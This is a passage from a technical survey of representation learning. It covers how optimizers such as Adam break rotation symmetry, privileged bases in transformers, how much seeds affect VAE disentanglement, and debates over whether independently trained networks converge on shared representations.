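Weight decay is the most common of these in practice. It balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients, and the two kinds of balance usually conflict. In the example with different units, network B would end with (x₁, 3.16x₂), because a large input needs only small weights. *Neural Thermodynamics* shows that training with both influences leads to a compromise between the two.

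Gradient flow also breaks the alignment because it keeps W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ, the matrix version of a² − b², at its starting value. Networks with different starting weights therefore reach different representations.

Transforming the outputs affects the balanced representation in a way that transforming the inputs does not. If the second label is in millimetres, the representation becomes (x₁, 10x₂), up to rotation and scale. Networks trained on labels in different units therefore learn different geometries, while those trained on the same units agree on a geometry that depends partly on the choice of units. The factors x₁ and x₂ are the same whichever units are used, so this agreement is not evidence that the geometry is right.

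The other three exceptions concern the course of training and the data. A run can stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not minimal. Each network's data can contain features that the other network's data lacks. The aligned solution can also lie where the loss curves too sharply for SGD, with its finite steps, to settle there, a limit known as the edge of stability.

Ziyin and Chuang argue that their result reverses the usual question about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, so that we now need to explain why networks depart from alignment rather than why they align. That is true within their model. But real networks align far less well, and the theorem gives little reason to expect closer alignment, because practitioners commonly use weight decay and labels that no linear map can predict.

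### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how much a network's hidden layer can vary while the network computes the same function. They derived all the solutions of a two-layer linear network with weights W₁ and W₂, without assuming a particular training method. In one task, which was to place items in a hierarchy, they could choose a perfect solution whose hidden activity, plotted in two dimensions, formed the outline of an elephant.

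To compare solutions, they used the similarity matrix, which contains the inner product of the hidden representations for every pair of inputs. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change this matrix. The table shows how different requirements affect it, where X contains all the training inputs.

| Requirement besides a perfect fit | Quantity minimized | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Almost arbitrary |
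| Robustness to noise in the inputs | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Small weights | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique, but generally a different one |

In the two-weight network, whether noise favours some solutions over others depends on where it is added. Noise in the input is multiplied by ab, which is 1 for every solution, so it adds the same error to all of them. If each weight instead receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared error rises by about (a² + b²)σ², which is 4.46σ² at (2.06, 0.49) but only 2σ² at (1, 1).

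Low error on new data does not determine the similarity matrix either. Braun and colleagues proved that solutions with the lowest error on a second data set can still have almost arbitrary hidden representations. So if trained networks in this model have orderly representations, good generalization can't be the reason.

Robustness to weight noise is closely related to the implicit regularization of SGD. In a two-layer network whose label noise is equally strong in every output direction, the gradient-norm term of this regularization is a weighted sum of ‖W₁X‖² and ‖W₂‖². The coefficients affect only the overall scale of the hidden layer, so SGD with noisy labels favours the same similarity matrix, up to scale, as robustness to weight noise does.

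Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units and ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, to classify handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In other tests they expanded the hidden layer without changing the function, for example by adding units that have no effect on the output. Noise in the weights generally harmed these expanded networks faster than the originals.

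This freedom can mislead people who compare networks. Researchers often test whether two networks process information alike by using linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from the other's. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well this prediction worked depended mainly on which type of solution the two networks had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

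### Why a symmetric procedure has no preferred axes

Even the unique similarity matrices determine the hidden layer only up to a rotation. SGD, weight decay and robustness to weight noise can select a geometry, meaning which inputs lie close together, but in these linear networks they don't select the axes.

This follows from a symmetry argument, which Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) illustrate in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* with two people who use gradient descent to solve the same regression problem. One of them writes the data and starting weights in a rotated coordinate system. After every step, that person's weights are the same as the other's, but rotated.

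The same reasoning applies to a hidden layer if rotating the layer, with the next layer undoing the rotation, leaves the loss unchanged, if rotated starting weights are as probable as the original ones, and if a run from rotated starting weights ends at the rotated result. Every orientation of the learned axes is then equally likely over random seeds. With two factors, orientations repeat every 90 degrees when order and sign don't matter, so the chance that the learned axes come within 5 degrees of the ground-truth factors in either direction is 10/90, or about 11 percent.

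Li and colleagues list which parts of training have this symmetry in fully connected networks:

| Part of training | Treats all rotations alike | Treats only reorderings and sign flips alike |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD, with or without momentum | Adam, AdaGrad |
| Starting weights | Independent draws from one Gaussian | Independent draws from another symmetric distribution |
| Penalty on the weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |

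They studied rotations of the input, where the symmetry measurably increases the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose each input has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. A learner that treats all rotations alike can use only the inner products between a new input and the training inputs. If the new input's non-zero coordinate was always zero in training, those inner products are all zero for both signs, so the learner has to guess. Li and colleagues also proved that on one natural task with d input coordinates, fully connected networks trained in the symmetric way need on the order of d² examples, while a fixed number is enough for convolutional networks, whose design treats pixels as special.

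### What can break the symmetry

A training procedure can select axes only if some part of it treats individual coordinates differently from mixtures of them. In a VAE's objective, the encoder's diagonal covariance does this. A sparsity penalty does too, because rotation changes the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, though in the earlier linear example the wrong axes had the smallest sum.

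Nonlinearities that act on each coordinate separately break the architecture's rotational symmetry. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Because the results differ, a later layer can't simply undo a rotation that comes before a ReLU.

Neuroscientists study two related constraints, that neurons can't fire at negative rates and that firing uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) argues that together these constraints make individual neurons selective for individual factors. For example, suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two neurons represent them linearly, each with just enough added activity to avoid negative values. If each neuron represents one factor, it needs an offset of 1, and the total average squared activity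 is 2(⅓ + 1), or about 2.7. If the neurons represent the factors rotated by 45 degrees, each needs an offset of √2 because both factors can be extreme at once, and the total rises to 2(⅓ + 2), or about 4.7.

Whether separate neurons have the lower penalty depends on which combinations of factor values occur. If the factors are never both large, so that the points fill a diamond with corners at 1 and −1 on each axis, the penalty is about 2.3 for separate neurons and only 1.3 for the rotated ones, so the best representation mixes the factors. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) derives exact conditions on the data under which each neuron of an optimal linear autoencoder with these constraints represents a single factor. As with perpendicular decoder columns, the constraint selects axes reliably, but whether they match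 the ground-truth factors depends on the data.

### How Adam depends on the coordinates

The optimizer can break the symmetry even when the loss and the architecture don't. Adam, the most common optimizer for large networks, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. As a result, every weight moves by the same amount in the first step, either up or down.

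If the gradient is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in any coordinate system, while Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam steps along (1, −1) in the new axes. In the original axes that direction is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from Adam's first step. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that rotating the coordinates doesn't affect the path SGD takes, whereas Adam's path is unaffected by reordering the coordinates but can change when they are rotated. Flipping a coordinate's sign doesn't affect Adam's path either, because Adam scales its steps using squared gradients.

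*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) finds that rotating the data can change which decision boundary Adam learns, while gradient descent's result stays the same. The paper makes Adam invariant to rotation too by changing the coordinates in which it works.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, instead studied rotations inside a network that change neither the data nor the function the network computes. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, each attention head compares pieces of text using the product of two weight matrices, the queries and the keys. Rotating both matrices together doesn't change this product. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but whose query and key matrices differed by a rotation. Both transformers in a pair received the same data in the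 same order. With SGD, they continued to compute the same function, apart from rounding error. With Adam, they diverged in the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 percent.

The coordinates can therefore influence which function a network learns, as well as how it represents that function. Singh tested this by having optimizers recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 (built from three independent patterns) from too few measurements to determine it. All the methods fitted the measurements almost perfectly. Adam's answer had a relative error of 0.57, while a version of Adam that divides every step by one shared number had an error of 0.20. A third version, which kept some of Adam's separate scaling but respected the rotation symmetry, had an error of 0.46. Singh concludes that breaking the symmetry accounts for only about 30 percent of the gap. The rest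 arises because separate scaling speeds up the learning of weak patterns, which gradient descent learns late.

If the starting weights are independent draws from the same Gaussian, a rotated start is another draw from the same distribution, so Adam's dependence on the coordinates does not make one rotated start better than another on average. Adam can still make the final features line up with the coordinates the computer uses to store the weights.

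### Privileged bases in transformers

Researchers first noticed such an alignment in language models. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers read and write through linear maps, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the maps to compensate. In theory, then, no coordinate should be special, but Tim Dettmers found that in large models a few coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than any other. Researchers say that such a network has a privileged basis.

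Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates for one token should look like Gaussian draws. The kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the axes for the same activity.

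Elhage and colleagues then eliminated possible causes of the outliers. Replacing the normalization step with one that treats all rotations alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its loss, which was evidence against rounding errors as the cause. When they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, the outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the coordinates that the layers used. When each layer had a different rotation, the outliers almost disappeared everywhere, so they seem to arise when many layers share the same coordinates. Both models performed as well as the original. The researchers provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, mainly because they knew of no other strong influence that depended on the coordinates.

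Later experiments tested this by changing the optimizer. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam but stayed at the Gaussian value with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of about 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp and 3 with SGD. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's statistics. OrthoAdam and a change to the attention mechanism together reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming performance.

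These results explain fairly well why the special coordinates arise, but not what they represent. The same coordinates have extreme values whatever the input text, so Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are meaningless by-products of the optimizer. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with these coordinates. Either way, several models without the alignment performed equally well, so a model doesn't need it.

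Adam also doesn't seem to lead different runs to the same axes. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) compared two language models of about 125 million parameters, trained from different seeds with AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. Oskin rotated one model so that the directions it reads its predictions from matched the other's, then compared the directions in which the two represented intermediate concepts. These were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as the 91.4 degrees for random orientations. Repeating the measurement within a single model gave about 20 degrees, so noise can't explain the difference between the models.

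Oskin also showed that a designer can choose the axes freely. In each of eight runs, Oskin drew a random set of axes before training and added a penalty that discouraged correlations between coordinates along those axes. Seven runs trained successfully, and in all seven the penalty selected the assigned axes, even though these had nothing to do with the text. The seven runs scored within the normal range on two language benchmarks, although their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5.

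## How far the selected solution depends on seeds, settings and the data

A VAE's diagonal encoder makes some axes score better than others on its objective, so in principle every successful run could end with the same latent variables. Locatello and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained six variants of the VAE, including the β-VAE, each with an added penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They used seven sets of images with known factors, six strengths of each penalty and 50 seeds, for a total of 12,600 runs. All runs used the same architecture, optimizer and number of latent coordinates (ten), so the experiment did not test the effect of changing those.

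### What explains the scores

Locatello and colleagues scored every model on six measures of disentanglement and calculated how much of the variance in scores the experimenter's choices explained. The choice of objective explained 37 percent on average. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the seed. A model with a good seed and a badly chosen penalty strength often outscored a model with a bad seed and a well-chosen penalty strength, and no method was consistently the best.

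These percentages depend on the settings tested, since a wider range of penalties would have given the settings a larger share. Still, scores such as MIG ignore the order and sign of the coordinates, so two runs with clearly different scores must have learned representations that differ in more than order or sign. Two runs with the same low score may also differ, because there are many ways to mix factors.

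As the penalties grew stronger, the latent values sampled from the encoder generally became less correlated. But for most methods the encoder's means, which are used as the representation, became more correlated.

Later experiments also showed large differences between seeds. When Simon and colleagues trained β-VAEs on Shapes3D, MIG averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across seeds. They also measured DCI disentanglement, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. Its standard deviation was 0.30 on Shapes3D and 0.10 on dSprites. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with β-VAEs varying more on dSprites than on Shapes3D, where no model's DCI standard deviation exceeded 0.09. The size of the seed's effect therefore seems to depend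 on details of the implementation.

Newer methods have raised average scores more than they have reduced the spread. The method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) averaged a DCI score of 0.84 on Shapes3D, with a standard deviation of 0.11. FactorVAE, one of the six older variants, averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The new method scored only 0.46 on the robot-arm images of MPI3D and 0.37 on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars.

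### Choosing a good run without labels

Dependence on the seed would matter less if researchers could recognize the good runs. Locatello and colleagues checked whether the reconstruction error, the ELBO or other quantities that need no labels predicted disentanglement, and found no clear pattern.

They also took the settings that scored best for one seed, trained with them on another seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the transferred settings did at least as well.

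| Where the settings came from | Did at least as well as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% |

Chance would give about 50 percent. The best result requires labels for the data set one wants to analyse. For someone without those labels, the third or fourth row applies, and even with good settings that person wouldn't know which seed to keep.

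Another option is to prefer settings whose runs agree with each other. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) does this with a score called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking. The score is a good guide to correctness if disentangled runs resemble each other and entangled runs go wrong in different ways. But a score based on agreement could reward an error that entangled runs share. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) found such an error in four entangled β-VAEs trained on Shapes3D. In each, two latent coordinates together encoded wall colour and orientation, with colour as the angle around the centre of the plane they form and orientation as the distance from it.

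Some papers report only the best seed. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) treats the initialization as a setting to tune and picks the best of ten seeds. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports the seed with the lowest reconstruction error out of ten and acknowledges that this is a best case. Such results show that a method can reach a good solution, but not how likely a new run is to reach one.

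The difference between good and bad runs can appear early. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) followed 25 runs of a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. Early disentanglement scores correlated with final scores at 0.49 to 0.78. Stopping weak runs early could therefore save computing time on benchmarks, but calculating the early scores requires data whose underlying factors are known.

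### Changing the images but not the factors

Zietlow and colleagues suspected that VAEs do well on standard test images because the axes that best satisfy the objective happen to match the factors. To test this, they altered the images to move those axes while keeping the factors the same.

A linear example shows how a faint change can do this. Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels and two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1. The factors change the image in perpendicular directions, and the squared lengths of the decoder's columns are 110 and 100. The principal components, which a linear VAE would find, are then the factors. Now suppose a pattern, perpendicular to both directions, also changes every pixel by 0.05 for each unit of z₁ + z₂. This adds 4,096 × 0.05², or about 10.2, to both squared lengths, and the inner product of the columns rises from 0 to 10.2. The total variance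 grows by only about 10 percent, but the principal components turn by 32 degrees because the two columns were almost equally long.

The factors are still independent and, apart from the faint pattern, determine the image as before. Random noise of the same size would not change the principal components, because it adds equal variance in every direction.

A nonlinear VAE responds to the local version of this structure, so Zietlow and colleagues had a neural network find suitable patterns:

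1. They trained β-VAEs on the original images several times and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled runs, as measured by MIG.
2. They froze the encoders of both and trained a third network that turns an image's true factors into a faint pattern to add to it. Its loss was low when the entangled model could reconstruct the altered image well and the disentangled model could not. Both decoders continued to adapt.
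3. They added the patterns to the whole data set and trained new models from scratch.

The pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds for the original images, the altered images, and images with unstructured noise of the same maximum size.

| Method | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise |
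|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On Shapes3D, altering the images with the designed patterns cut every VAE's score by more than half, while noise lowered none of them. Both had almost no effect on Permutation Contrastive Learning (PCL), which is not a VAE. The dSprites results are less clear, because noise alone hurt FactorVAE more than the designed patterns did. The results also depend on which score is used. The designed patterns lowered the β-VAE's DCI score on Shapes3D from 0.73 to 0.43, but noise alone lowered it to 0.56.

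Retuning did not solve the problem. Much stronger penalties restored some of the disentanglement, but only when the models switched off so many latent coordinates that they could no longer represent all the factors.

This problem differs from the one in the impossibility theorem. The altered images have a different distribution from the originals, so a method can succeed on both, and PCL did about equally well on both. The experiment shows that the VAE's success depends on a property that images can lose while their factors stay the same. It doesn't show how often natural images lack this property, because Zietlow and colleagues used the true factors to design patterns that would make VAEs fail.

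### Why SlowVAE failed despite its proof

SlowVAE and PCL both learn from sequences of images. PCL trains a classifier to distinguish real sequences from shuffled ones. SlowVAE assumes that most factors hardly change from one image to the next and a few change a lot. This assumption removes the freedom to rotate the latent variables, and its developers proved that the model is identifiable. Yet SlowVAE's MIG on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13.

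The proof applies to models that fit the data distribution perfectly, but training maximizes the ELBO, which is the log-likelihood minus a gap. The likelihood is highest at the true factors because of the assumption about sequences, while the diagonal encoder makes the gap smaller for perpendicular directions. If turning the axes away from the factors reduces the gap by more than it reduces the log-likelihood, the ELBO is highest at the wrong axes.

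Zietlow and colleagues conclude that SlowVAE relies more on the local structure of the images than on the sequences. They did not measure the two effects separately, but PCL's stability fits their conclusion, since PCL has no noisy encoder. An identifiability proof for a model therefore may not apply to the procedure that trains it.

### Correlated factors

The standard test sets also contain every combination of factors equally often, which is rare in real-world data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of body height and foot length, which are correlated in any sample of people, even though it is easy to imagine one changing without the other.

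Träuble and colleagues proved that when the factors are correlated, a model whose prior treats its latent variables as independent can match the data distribution only if those variables are entangled. Suppose height and foot length are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A disentangled model with an independent prior would generate too many tall people with small feet, and its average log-likelihood would be at least −½ log(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 below the maximum. But the sum and difference of the two factors are independent, so a model that uses "overall size" and "feet relative to height" as its latent variables can fit perfectly. The solutions are therefore no longer equally likely, and the wrong one has the higher likelihood.

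To see whether the methods' other biases could overcome this, Träuble and colleagues trained the same six VAE variants on images in which they had correlated one pair of factors. The whole study included 4,260 models. On Shapes3D, they correlated object size with viewing angle and measured how hard it was to separate the two in the latent variables. The score was 0.08 with no correlation, 0.13 with a weak one and 0.38 with the strongest, while the typical score for other pairs stayed near 0.09. When the correlation was strong, one latent coordinate typically followed the line along which size and angle rose together, and another ran across it. The effect was much smaller on dSprites (0.17, versus 0.13 for other pairs) and MPI3D (0.20, versus 0.16).

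A little extra information helped a lot. With 100 labelled images, a linear correction to the trained models reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement, however strong the correlation was.

One can also drop the assumption that the latent factors are independent. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that every combination of latent values be possible, and reports relative improvements of more than 60 percent on common benchmarks with correlated factors. Simon and colleagues' second theorem uses a similar condition, and their normalizing flows recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones. But real data may not meet this condition. For body height and foot length, the data would have to include at least a few very tall people with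 tiny feet.

### Whether natural images have helpful structure

One reply to these failures is that natural images may have enough structure to reveal their factors, even if VAEs don't always find them. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proved that the factors can be recovered if they are sufficiently non-Gaussian and the generator is a local isometry, meaning it preserves small distances. The generator only has to be a local isometry after one has stretched each factor separately and mixed the results linearly, so the factors need not change the image in perpendicular directions.

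Their method first finds each image's nearest neighbours, performs PCA within each neighbourhood and combines the local results into coordinates for the whole data set. With unlimited data, these coordinates match the stretched factors up to a linear map. The method then uses ICA to remove that map. In the earlier example with x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, it would recover z₁ and z₂ if they were uniform instead of Gaussian. But a linear VAE would still return the principal components.

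Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight collections of realistic images made by StyleGAN2, an image-generating network. Each collection had two known factors, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between each learned coordinate and the factor paired with it. On one set of cat images, their method scored 0.97, while an autoencoder designed to use few latent dimensions scored 0.39. Their method succeeded on all eight collections, while the autoencoders, including a β-VAE, did no better than PCA. Horan and colleagues did not tune the autoencoders thoroughly, so these results are weak evidence about how well VAEs could do on such images.

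The results show that photographs with complicated content can have helpful structure, but the test conditions were favourable. Horan and colleagues took their factors from the principal directions of StyleGAN2's internal representation and varied them independently and evenly. They also had 3,000 images for only two factors, or about 55 values per factor. Covering ten factors as densely would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ images, and they note that sparser data can mislead methods of this kind. Natural generators are also unlikely to be exact isometries, but *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) extends the theory to generators that are approximately isometric.

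### Models that come out similar each time

Willetts and Paige (2021) found in *I Don't Need u* that retrained models agree reasonably well without any labels. They compared three kinds of model on handwritten digits, house numbers and the photographs of CIFAR-10: a plain VAE; the identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues, which receives the class label as an extra variable called u; and VaDE, a VAE that has to discover its own clusters in the data. They trained 480 models, with ten seeds per configuration, and used the MCC to compare runs with each other.

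VaDE and the iVAE did not differ significantly in stability (p = 0.42), and the plain VAE was only slightly less stable. Willetts and Paige don't dispute the impossibility results, but they argue that each architecture tends to group the data in its own way, and that this grouping can replace the labels if it is the same in every training run.

However, the comparison with the iVAE is a weaker test than it looks. The iVAE's theorem requires at least 2d + 1 different labels for d Gaussian latent variables, so ten classes are enough for only four latent variables. These models had between 50 and 200 latent variables, so the theorem did not guarantee identifiability for the iVAE either, as Willetts and Paige acknowledge.

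The agreement was also far from complete. VaDE's average MCC ranged from 0.44 to 0.81 across configurations, and a correlation of 0.5 means that two coordinates share only a quarter of their variance. These averages may be too high, because Willetts and Paige count 55 pairs among ten runs, which form only 45 different pairs. If the other ten compare each run with itself, excluding them lowers the range to 0.31–0.77.

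The images have no known factors, so these figures measure reproducibility, not correctness. Willetts and Paige checked correctness on artificial data with five known sources, and VaDE recovered them at least as well as the iVAE. But they generated those data in 20 segments with different means and variances, which gave VaDE real groups to discover.

More recent studies have counted how many individual latent variables recur. *From Core to Detail* (2026) trained four VAE variants on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. Between 4 and 11 of the 32 latent variables were stable across seeds, depending on the variant. For one variant, the count fell from 11 to 9 when variables had to be stable across five seeds instead of three. Some of the unstable variables may have been passive coordinates.

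Runs agree more closely on scientific data with a few dominant sources of variation. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) trained ten VAEs with two latent variables on simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. After the latent variables were reordered and their signs flipped to match, the average correlation between runs was 0.84, and no pair fell below 0.6. *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) compared 50 runs with 20 latent variables each, and suggests that reproducibility reflects how the models represent El Niño, the dominant climate pattern in the region.

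This fits Rolínek and colleagues' rectangle experiment, in which the β-VAE reliably found the right axes only when one side was clearly longer than the other.

### Which changes the selection survives

VAEs trained with different seeds learn some of the same latent variables, mainly when the data have a few clearly separated sources of variation. They do not reliably learn the same variables when the settings change, and researchers have found no dependable way to choose the settings without labels.

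There is less evidence about architecture. Willetts and Paige used three types of network, and the type affected how well runs agreed. For VaDE on CIFAR-10 with 50 latent variables, the average MCC was 0.71 for fully connected networks, 0.72 for convolutional ones and 0.81 for residual networks. With 200 latent variables, the averages fell to 0.52, 0.47 and 0.58, respectively. But Willetts and Paige compared each network only with others of the same type and size, so these figures don't show whether a convolutional and a residual network find the same latent variables.

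The format of the data may matter most, because retraining with new seeds can't expose an error that comes from it. Every run uses the same pixels, so if their format biases training towards the wrong axes, the runs may agree on those axes. A more informative test would be to re-encode the images without changing their content, for example with different contrast or colour coordinates, and check whether training recovers the same latent variables. Latent variables that change depend at least partly on the encoding, while those that remain could still be wrong for other reasons.

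## Whether independently trained networks learn the same factors

The VAEs in these experiments learned from unlabelled images. Most claims that networks agree are about larger models trained in other ways, such as image classifiers and language models. Some researchers claim that these networks share a geometry, meaning that inputs close together in one network are also close together in another. Others claim that they share individual factors, meaning that a direction or feature in one network has a counterpart in another.

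Two networks can learn the same factors without having the same distances between inputs, and vice versa. Suppose one network represents two uncorrelated factors of equal variance as (z₁, z₂), and another represents them as the 45-degree rotation (u₁, u₂). Both networks have the same distances between inputs, but each coordinate of one has a correlation of only about 0.71 in magnitude with either coordinate of the other. A third network with the coordinates (z₁, 10z₂) has the same factors as the first but different nearest neighbours, because z₂ now dominates the distances.

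Researchers measure shared geometry by passing the same inputs through both networks and comparing distances or neighbours. They measure shared factors by matching individual directions, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### How many neighbours two networks share

The best-known claim about geometry is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different objectives, training data and even kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k inputs closest to input i in networks A and B, their score is the average over all inputs of

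|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The comparison between a vision model and a language model used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model received the images, and the language model received the captions. The score is the share of an image's ten nearest neighbours whose captions are also among the ten nearest to that image's caption.

Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Random lists would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

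### Correcting the scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. One measure it studied, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' inner products between all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 when one network's centered inner products are a scaled copy of the other's. Unrelated representations have a positive CKA, which grows with their effective number of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and about 100 effective dimensions in each network, the average CKA for random pairings is about 0.10.

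Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two 30-layer models, they report the highest of 900 scores.

Gröger and colleagues corrected both distortions by shuffling the captions many times and recomputing the best match each time. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

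(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 therefore becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the original trend was limited to neighbour overlap, and that researchers do not agree on what the representations converge to.

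Even neighbour overlap depends on how many inputs one compares. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. With few images, both models may pick the same car as another car's nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

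Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Overlap between images and text stayed stable when k grew to 1 percent of the collection, and longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

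### Why the studies disagree

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of this disagreement comes from comparing different properties of the same models. They measured how much an input's ten nearest neighbours overlap between two models, using up to 16,384 images. The test becomes finer as the collection grows, because the ten nearest inputs lie closer. Doubling the collection multiplied the overlap by about 0.67 for vision–language pairs, 0.86 for pairs of vision models and 0.99 for pairs of Pythia-410M language models that differed only in their seed. Chance overlap would halve. Retraining the same language model thus preserved even fine neighbourhoods, which is much stronger agreement than anyone has found between images and text.

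Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibrating the best match over layers. The pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the threshold τ, and that may not be the pair with the highest actual score. So a model family can lose its upward trend because τ rises quickly with model size. The table shows the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA, averaged over vision models.

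| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibrating the best match |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared the middle layers or the last layers instead, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families. So it is still unclear whether distances converge as models grow, and some of these families have only three sizes.

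Preprocessing matters at least as much. With the original preprocessing, which clips extreme values, the trend at the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, it was −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A few coordinates with extreme values, like those in the residual stream, might explain such a reversal, but Shi and colleagues did not establish the cause.

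*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that global structure converges too, based on spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by two models' trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees mostly measures local structure again.

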